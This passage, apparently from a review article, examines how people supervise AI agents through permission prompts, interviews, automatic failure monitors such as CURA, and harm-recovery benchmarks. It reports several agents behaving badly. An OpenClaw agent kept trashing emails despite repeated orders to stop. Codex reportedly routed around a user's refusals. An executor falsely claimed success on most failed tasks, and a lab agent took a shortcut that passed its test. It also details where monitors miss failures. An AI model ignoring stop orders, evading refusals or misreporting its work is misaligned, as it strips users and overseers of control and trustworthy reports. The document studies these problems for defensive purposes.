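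Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Turan's model assumes this kind of decline, but these testers missed most dangerous commands even at the beginning. Unless the researchers placed the dangerous command at random, the people who saw it late may have been those who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain part of the decline.

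Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring their approval as well would have raised the rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but they would have been asked about every action.

The test is good evidence that people can approve dangerous requests without attending to them, but 13.6% isn't an estimate for people working on their own projects. The testers had no files to lose and little reason to protect an artificial environment. People may respond differently when they recognise that a command would delete their own work. Willison (2026), a programmer who discussed the results in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He notes that the automatic check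 still missed 11% of the commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model judged how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Unlike CowCorpus, this method can count harm that the user never noticed. Serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

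These percentages alone don't show which mode is safer overall, because that also depends on how often each mode led to a flag. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode across all sessions. Users also chose the mode themselves, and may have kept manual approval for work they considered risky.

Claude Code's users mostly write software, which they can test before release and often restore from an earlier version. Anthropic notes that this makes software unusually well suited to supervision by monitoring, and that the shift to monitoring may be slower in fields where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it. A programmer who interrupts Claude one step too late may only have to undo an edit, but a late interruption can't reverse a disclosure made in a loan application.

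## Interviews and incident reports from people who supervise agents

Usage records show when people take over from an agent, but rarely what they were watching for or why they let other actions pass. Interviews can provide some of this information. Chen and colleagues' qualitative evidence suggested that people with working controls sometimes failed to use them at the right moment. People who supervise agents outside experiments describe similar problems and have improvised their own safeguards.

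### What goes wrong, and what people keep from the agent

*Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies users of agents that operate a screen, such as OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use. The researchers analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 users, most of them students or technology workers.

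Some of these users had already suffered harm. One agent ordered two items without telling the user. Another chose flights on the 18th and 27th instead of the 19th and 26th. A third accidentally clicked the button that ended a long screen recording, and the user lost all the footage. A traveller can correct the dates before paying, but the recording could have been saved only if the agent had asked before clicking.

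Many posts describe what people feared an agent would do, such as stay logged in to their accounts, delete their files or expose what it captured in screenshots. These fears help explain why people restrict agents, but they don't show that any of this happened. The researchers did not measure how common any problem was.

Several of the users' defences take effect before the agent starts. One interviewee used a phone feature that gives apps blank data instead of personal information, and didn't use agents for sensitive business documents. Others ran the agent on a second device, in a virtual machine or inside a single folder. An agent can't disclose data it never receives, so these measures work even if nobody is watching. They are less useful when the task requires the data, such as a loan application that won't be approved without the applicant's income.

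Users also wanted agents to ask before sensitive actions, but complained that constant confirmations slowed the agents down. One interviewee wanted questions only at "critical junctures", with the context clearly displayed. Another pointed out that this requires a clear signal for when a person is needed.

Slowness also made live supervision unattractive. One Reddit user reported that an agent took over two hours to do a three-minute task. A slow agent gives its supervisor time to react, but few people will watch a screen for two hours when they could do the task themselves in three minutes. One interviewee also found it "considerably difficult" to end a task midway.

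### Why developers choose each form of oversight

Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All were experienced users of agents, and 12 used them daily. The developers chose among four forms of oversight according to what they expected to go wrong and how serious a mistake would be.

| Form | What developers do | Why they choose it | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
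| Control in advance | Write standing instructions; list files the agent may not delete | They have seen or can imagine a particular failure | The agent sometimes ignores instructions, and some developers never change the defaults |
| Joint planning | Revise the plan with the agent, split up the task, write a key piece of code themselves | Several solutions are possible, and changing a design is easier than changing finished code | They can't tell how much detail the agent needs |
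| Real-time monitoring | Glance at the log; stop a run that takes unusually long | The agent may be stuck or drifting from the plan | The agent's stated reasons can be wrong, and correcting it midway often fails |
| Later review | Read the changed code and run tests | They need to know that the result works and fits the rest of the software | Unfamiliar code is slow to read, and every correction requires another review |

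Developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Dhanorkar and Passi suggest this was because they gave agents small tasks, which often took a minute or less in important software. A developer could check each result before assigning the next task, so careful planning partly replaced live supervision. The loan applicant could do the same by assigning one page at a time, provided she told the agent to stop before clicking "Next".

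Developers reviewed the agent's work more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype she needed only for a demonstration.

Reviewers also took shortcuts. They treated a good plan as evidence of what the agent had done, accepted code that passed its tests, skimmed the output, or trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer reviewed every line of a feature, thought the lines "looked legit", and released it, though he had not known the programming language a month earlier.

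Dhanorkar and Passi regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can check. But the earlier experiments showed that code can pass its tests with a hidden defect, and that a good plan can still end in a wrong result. Trusting an agent is especially risky when the reviewer doesn't know the subject well, because they are then least able to recognise its mistakes.

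Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most participants had generous budgets for using agents. The researchers asked in interviews what people did before, during and after the agent's work, and the division into four forms partly reflects those questions.

### What makes people read a permission request

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. Some chose more than one answer.

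The content of a request had the most effect on how carefully people read it. About 77% read more carefully if the agent asked to change or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so if the request was unexpected. Familiarity had the opposite effect, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they "stopped caring" because the agent kept "asking for similar permissions". Interviewees also approved requests quickly when there were too many to read, when a deadline was close, or when the agent worked in an isolated environment that limited the damage.

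Nearly everyone (98%) was more willing to let an agent read than do other things, while 62% would never give it access to sensitive data. These preferences can conflict on the loan form, where the seemingly harmless instruction "Read the files in this folder" gives the agent access to the hospital bill.

Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of what users prefer, because people approve requests out of fatigue or haste. An agent that learned from these approvals would copy people's lapses, as would one that learned from records of users' interventions.

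Writing rules in advance does not always prevent bad approvals. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules written by users blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having an AI model review it. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act, and they then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

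Refusing a request can also fail. One interviewee was using OpenAI's Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. After a while Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. Finding another route after a refusal may be what the user wants, but it may also lead to the outcome she meant to forbid. If the applicant stops the agent from typing her relatives' phone numbers, it might upload a document that contains them. To rule that out, she would need to tell the agent not to give the lender any data about her relatives.

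All these figures depend on people describing their own attention accurately. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read requests carefully. Most of Anthropic's paid testers, who had little at stake, approved a dangerous command, so people who say they read requests carefully may still miss dangerous ones. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented.

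### Four conditions for effective oversight

Samir Passi, who co-wrote the study of 17 developers, also worked on a report for the research institute Data & Society. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that effective oversight has four conditions:

- **Knowledge:** The user understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. The loan applicant would need to know that agents often fill in optional boxes.
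- **Observation:** She can see and interpret the agent's actions and assumptions, including what it has typed on page three.
- **Control:** She can restrict the agent's tools and data, require confirmation or forbid an action.
- **Timely intervention:** She can pause, redirect or stop the agent before an error grows, which here means before it clicks "Next".

The fourth condition depends on the other three. Passi and Singh argue that developers tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and confirmation prompts, but neglect knowledge and observation because these are harder to design for. Recording everything doesn't solve the problem. When researchers gave five cooperating agents one question about the birthplaces of American presidents, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. A user could hardly read all that while the agents were working.

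Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group.

That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average, so the answer was within the range the test accepted. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked, after the run. They had designed the tests to be reviewed this way, so nobody was watching when the agent chose the fly, and a pause button would have made no difference. Checking the final number more carefully wouldn't have helped either, because it was nearly right.

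The late discovery did little damage because this was a test the team could repeat. In a real study, the same shortcut with a less typical fly could have produced a false finding.

The lead researcher had a quicker check for another task, classifying leg movements. He plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they didn't, he knew at a glance that something was wrong. But the plot could still look plausible if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, so even a well-chosen visual check misses some errors.

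This evidence comes from one laboratory whose staff were looking for agents' failures. It also isn't fully independent of the interviews with developers, since Passi worked on both.

### An inbox cleanup that would not stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment research at Meta, tried to stop an agent from deleting her emails. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and that she could message from her phone. Fortune (2026) and Krebs on Security (2026) both reported the incident from her posts on X. Her account and screenshots, which the press quoted at length, give the following sequence:

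1. For weeks, the agent worked well on a "toy inbox" that Yue used for testing.
2. She asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to.
3. The real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the session, a process called compaction. Yue believes it lost her instruction at this point.
4. The agent wrote, "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", except for emails on its keep list, according to The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*. The danger was now visible in the chat.
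5. Yue told it not to do this and then repeatedly ordered it to stop, but it continued.
6. She ran to the Mac mini and ended all the agent's processes. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue saw the messages, understood the danger and objected while there were still emails to save, but she had no stop control that worked from her phone, and the one that did work was in another room. A chat message stops an agent only if the agent acts on it, whereas ending its processes works however the agent responds.

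If Yue's explanation is correct, the agent had lost her safeguard before anything looked wrong. Her instruction was a form of action confirmation, but it existed only as text in the agent's context. She could have prevented the deletions by giving the agent permission to read but not delete her email, because that restriction would have survived compaction.

The cause is still uncertain. When Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. That answer seems to contradict her explanation, but her question had just reminded the agent of the rule, and Passi and Singh warn that agents' accounts of their own behaviour are often wrong. Before the incident, Yue had removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could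 find in the agent's files, but she thought she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Afterwards, the agent saved a rule to its memory file requiring explicit approval before bulk operations. After compaction, an agent may be able to recover a saved rule more easily than a chat instruction, but it still has to read and follow the rule.

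Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success with a test inbox had made her overconfident. That inbox was too small to cause the problem she believes made the agent fail, so she learned little from those weeks about how the agent would handle the real one.

People share incidents like Yue's because something went wrong. Her post received nearly 10 million views, while the weeks when the same agent behaved as she wanted got no news coverage. Her experience shows that an order to stop can fail even when an expert gives it promptly, but one incident can't show how often that happens.

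## Tests of automatic alarms and of recovery after harm

Summer Yue could object to the deletion of her emails because she was reading the chat when the agent announced its plan. Many users aren't watching, and even an attentive reviewer can check only a limited number of requests, so there must be a way to decide when to involve them. The simplest is to let the agent ask for help when it is in trouble, but agents often fail without reporting it.

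### Failures that end with a claim of success

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 OSWorld tasks. It used the model qwen3.7-plus as a gate that judged whether the task was possible, a planner, and an executor that operated the screen. The agent fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71. In 64 of the 71 failures (90%), the executor claimed success, and in 61 of those it mentioned no obstacle. In six other failures the agent ran out of steps, and in the last one a content filter stopped it. The executor had a command for declaring failure but never used it.

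Its claims of success were correct in 267 of 331 cases (81%), so they were still somewhat informative. Their accuracy fell as runs got longer, from 88% for claims made within ten steps to 41% for those made after fifty steps.

The executor often noted its difficulties in its reasoning. In one failed browser task it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles", and then reported that it was done. Kumar and colleagues found no sign of deliberate deception. The executor's instructions may have partly caused such false reports, because they reserved the failure command for unrecoverable errors and told it not to question the gate's verdict. The gate wrongly let through seven impossible tasks, and in four of them the executor worked out that the task was impossible but deferred to the gate. Different instructions might produce more honest reports.

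A smaller agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, was wrong in 118 of its 214 claims of success. It reportedly declared failure 142 times, but many of those declarations may be runs that ran out of steps, since the 214 claims and the 147 runs that reached the step limit already add up to 361. The reported count therefore does not establish that this agent is more likely than the stronger one to report failure.

### How CURA raises an alarm

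CURA is a separate monitor that reads records the harness already keeps. It doesn't question the agent or use another language model. At each step it calculates six signals:

- how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "try again" or "not working"
- how unusual the step is in duration, length of reasoning, amount of output and change on the screen, compared with similar steps in successful runs
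- how far the new screen differs from a prediction based on successful runs
- how much text the model produces
- how widely the agent's visits are spread over different screens
- how new the recent screens are, with a lack of new screens counting as a warning

CURA expresses each signal as a distance from its normal value, measured in standard deviations, and adds the six together to get a step score Sₜ. One odd step means little, so a cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds up the evidence over time:

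Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

W starts at zero and can't fall below it. A normal step has a score Sₜ near zero, so it lowers W by about 0.5, while a strange step raises W. If all six signals stay half a standard deviation on the risky side, Sₜ is 3 and W rises by 2.5 per step. The alarm threshold is 16.97, so the alarm goes off at the seventh such step.

Kumar and colleagues set the alarm threshold with successful runs that they had not used to define normal behaviour. They began with a very high threshold and lowered it in stages, each time using a statistical test to check whether the share of successful runs that would set off the alarm was reliably below a chosen limit. They kept the last threshold that passed. With a limit of 10%, this procedure gives 95% confidence that at most 10% of successful runs will cause a false alarm.

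Here, "certified" means that there is a guaranteed limit on how many successful tasks the alarm interrupts. The certificate doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false or guarantee that the alarm detects any failures. It also holds only while successful runs resemble those used for calibration. When the researchers gave the agent a stronger planner without changing the alarm threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled.

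### What a supervisor would receive

At the 10% limit, CURA detected 42.3% of failures and raised false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs. The correct alarms came a median of 31 steps before the run ended. Over all 361 tasks, a supervisor would receive about 30 true alarms and 19 false ones, and no alarm for the other 41 failures.

| Limit on false alarms | True alarms | False alarms | Failures never flagged | Median steps before the end |
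|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 7 | 51 | 42 |
| 10% | 30 | 19 | 41 | 31 |
| 20% | 43 | 46 | 28 | 19 |

These counts include runs that the researchers used to set the thresholds. When they repeatedly held out some successful runs for testing, the 10% limit gave slightly lower rates of detected failures (41%) and false alarms (5.6%).

Much of CURA's benefit comes from detecting long runs. An alarm after 40 steps would have caught 24 of the 71 failures, with about 20 false alarms. CURA's other signals catch about six more failures. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed already used run length as a cue.

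As with a risk gate, a smaller share of alarms would be genuine if the agent were better. If it failed only 50 of 1,000 tasks, CURA's rates would give about 21 true alarms and 63 false ones. Frequent failures raise that share and can make an alarm look better than it is. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for repeated cycles in coding agents' work. At one setting, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were genuine. However, about 84% of the runs seem to have failed, judging by the reported gain over the base rate, so an alarm on every run would have been almost as precise. At its strictest setting, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures.

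The 31-step warning may also overstate the time available to prevent harm, because it is counted to the end of the run and harm can come much earlier. Half of the failed runs lasted no more than 23 steps, so the failures with long warnings came from unusually long runs. CURA detected 17 of 28 failures in tasks involving several applications, but only two of nine in the browser and none of five in the document editor and media player. The failures it missed were typically short and smooth.

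The loan form is a browser task, and if an agent types the applicant's diagnosis without hesitating, CURA has nothing unusual to add up. The task might not even count as a failure. OSWorld checks whether the agent has completed the task, so a similar test could give full marks to a form with the right income and an unneeded diagnosis. CURA's detection rate therefore covers failed tasks, and nobody has measured its rate for problematic actions.

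Automatic alarms can also miss errors in the plan. In one document-editing task, the agent smoothly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about style, and the result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. The same executor scored 0.99 when the researchers supplied the right content, and its behaviour looked equally healthy both times.

Some risks can be detected before the agent starts. A gate that checked tasks beforehand refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. It was meant only to inspect the computer, but it could also click, and in one run it left a temporary file on the desktop and an application open. Such a check is safest if the software running it cannot change anything.

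### What the 23 recoveries required

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether an alarm could lead to a rescue. They reran 70 of the 71 failed tasks, and 23 succeeded. The supervisor was another AI model, claude-opus-5, so the result doesn't show how well a person would respond.

The rescue used the looser 20% limit, at which the alarm went off in 38 of the 70 reruns. Claude then read the task, the plan, the recent steps and the current screenshot. It could send the executor a short correction or make it plan again, at most twice per task.

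Some of the 23 tasks would probably have succeeded without help, because the same agent can fail a task once and solve it the next time. The researchers consider 13 of the successes consistent with such variation, which leaves about ten that the supervisor may have caused. They didn't test giving help at random moments during a run, so the value of the alarm's timing is unknown. Separately, they had claude-opus-5 replace the planner from the start on every failed task, which also rescued 23. Both methods rescued 17 of the same tasks. The six that only the alarm-based method rescued suggest that some problems can be fixed only after work has begun.

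In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which tasks will fail. The 20% limit also flagged 46 tasks that the agent had originally solved, and eight of these failed when the researchers reran them with the supervisor available. The supervisor never intervened in two of the eight, so variation between runs explains those losses. Overall, the number of solved tasks rose by a net 15, from 290 to 305, and the supervisor was needed in roughly a quarter of all tasks.

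A person would face the same number of alarms with less time to deal with them. The model took about seven seconds per call, so 31 steps take at least three and a half minutes. Participants in the experiments with finished traces took about four minutes to find an error. Unless the agent pauses at the alarm, it could finish before its supervisor understands the problem. The supervisor also couldn't rely on CURA to identify the kind of problem, because its signals were hardly better than chance at separating failures that a new plan would fix from those it wouldn't.

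Stopping the agent at every alarm avoids the wait for an answer but also ends some runs that would have succeeded. At a threshold that stopped 10% of successful runs, the share of tasks solved fell from 80.3% to 72.3%. A product that ends a task when nobody answers would similarly lose good runs to false alarms.

### Monitors for stalls and drift

In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to detect two kinds of failure. In a stall, the agent repeats itself or makes no progress. In what they call silent semantic drift, each action looks sensible, but the agent has already departed from the user's goal, for example by choosing the wrong setting several steps earlier.

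Their aim was to save money. A small, cheap model does the work by default, and a large model steps in when a monitor calls for it:

1. The stuck monitor, a small text classifier, reads the agent's latest reasoning and actions. If its score passes a threshold, the large model takes over the next step.
2. The milestone monitor reads the same text along with the user's request, and estimates whether the agent has just completed a meaningful stage of the task.
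3. At each milestone, the large model checks the work done since the last one, using the agent's reasoning and actions and a screenshot from each end of the stage. It judges whether the agent is making progress and whether the screen matches what the user wanted.
4. If the work passes, the small model continues. If it doesn't, the large model takes over.

The researchers tested several pairs of models on OSWorld and on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. These are the pairs they also used to compare ways of timing the checks:

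| Benchmark and models | Small model alone | Large model alone | Both, with monitors | Tasks involving the large model | Steps taken by the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld: EvoCUA-8B, Kimi K2.5 | 43.3% | 60.1% | 58.2% | 48% | 41% |
| WebArena: AgentTrek-32B, GPT-5.2 | 30.3% | 60.1% | 58.8% | 73% | 56% |

The combination solved nearly as many tasks as the large model alone and cost 61% less per task on OSWorld and 38% less on WebArena. It would hardly be worthwhile with a person in place of the large model, because she would have to take about half of the steps.

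The study's evidence on timing is more useful for human oversight. Wei and colleagues compared their monitors with a check every three, five or seven steps, and reported the best of these schedules. With the monitors, agents solved 58.2% of tasks on OSWorld and 58.8% on WebArena, compared with 55.1% and 52.5% under the fixed schedule. The monitors also cost less on both. The OSWorld difference is small enough to be chance. The WebArena difference is harder to attribute to chance, and it is plausible because those tasks last only about ten steps, so a fixed schedule can easily miss the right moment. But the fixed schedule seems to have lacked the stuck monitor, so better-timed checks may not explain the whole gain.

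Stalls were much easier to recognise than milestones. On held-out data, the stuck monitor found 92% of stalled stretches, and 91% of its alerts were correct. The milestone monitor found 65% of milestones, and 59% of its alerts were correct. An AI model supplied the labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model. The researchers did not report how often the milestone checks caught drift.

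On the loan form, the milestone check could come one action too late, because page three is complete only after the agent clicks "Next". The large model would also need evidence that the applicant objects to sharing her relatives' numbers.

### Repairing the damage

When no alarm goes off, or nobody reacts in time, the remaining option is to limit the damage. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines harm recovery as taking a computer from a harmful state back to a safe one in a way that people would want. There are usually several ways to do this. An agent that has installed malicious software could disconnect the computer, remove the program, restore a backup or wipe the disk.

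To learn which recovery plans people prefer, the researchers had an AI model write hundreds of incidents and possible recovery plans. People with programming skills then made 1,150 comparisons, each between two plans for the same incident. They favoured plans they rated as fast and focused on the core problem. When the other ratings were equal, they tended to prefer the plan they rated as less thorough, perhaps because thorough plans seemed slow or complicated.

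People often disagreed, though. Two participants judged each of 150 pairs, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each plan in a pair was equally likely to be chosen, they made the same choice only about 58% of the time. A recovery agent that follows the average preference will therefore often choose a plan that the affected person wouldn't have chosen.

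BackBench, the benchmark in the same study, has 50 tasks that begin after the harm has occurred. They cover about 25 starting situations, each used once with a limit of 15 steps and once with a limit of 50. In one situation, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company's general chat channel. To recover well, the agent deletes the message, checks who can still open the file, posts the file in the right channel and explains the mistake.

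Li and colleagues compared three versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One worked without extra help. The other two generated several recovery plans and carried out the best one, chosen either by GPT-4.1 with a list of criteria or by a small model trained on the human judgements. People then compared the complete recoveries in pairs. The researchers converted the results into ratings like those used in chess, where a lead of d points gives this probability of winning a comparison:

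P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The version with the trained model was 120 points ahead of the unaided agent, which means people would prefer its recovery about 67% of the time. The version with the list of criteria was 75 points ahead, or about 61%. Neither lead is likely to be due to chance. It is less certain which of the two improved versions is better, because an AI judge ranked them in the opposite order.

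These are relative scores, and BackBench doesn't report how many harms the agents repaired. People may have preferred a recovery that fixed half the damage to one that fixed none. The agents' instructions also described what had gone wrong, which real agents often aren't told. Li and colleagues assume a separate detector has already found the harm. Without one, an agent that believes it has completed the loan form correctly has no reason to start a recovery.

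### What can be repaired

How much an agent can repair depends mainly on whether the harm has left the user's control.

| Harm | Possible repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed setting or stopped program | Restore the setting or restart the program | Lost time |
| Deleted or overwritten file | Restore a backup | Everything changed since the backup, or the whole loss if there is none |
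| Malicious software | Disconnect the computer, remove the program, change passwords | Data already stolen and attacks already carried out |
| Money sent to the wrong account | Ask the bank or the recipient to return it | The loss, if they refuse |
| File shared with the wrong people | Delete the message and withdraw access | Copies, and what people have already read |
| Relatives' phone numbers sent to a lender | Ask the lender to delete them | The lender's knowledge and any further sharing |

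Li and colleagues acknowledge that some damage is irreversible or needs resources that an agent doesn't have. For such cases, their instructions to the AI judge define a good outcome as one in which the agent records what was lost, tells the user clearly, protects what is left and prevents a repetition. This gives the loan applicant a chance to warn her relatives.

BackBench provides little evidence about disclosures to outsiders, because the instructions for writing recovery plans ruled out sending emails. The applicant's main remedy is to write to the lender. That message needs her approval too, because an agent that explains the mistake in too much detail could disclose the diagnosis again. She can review this plan better than the first one, because she now knows what was on page three.
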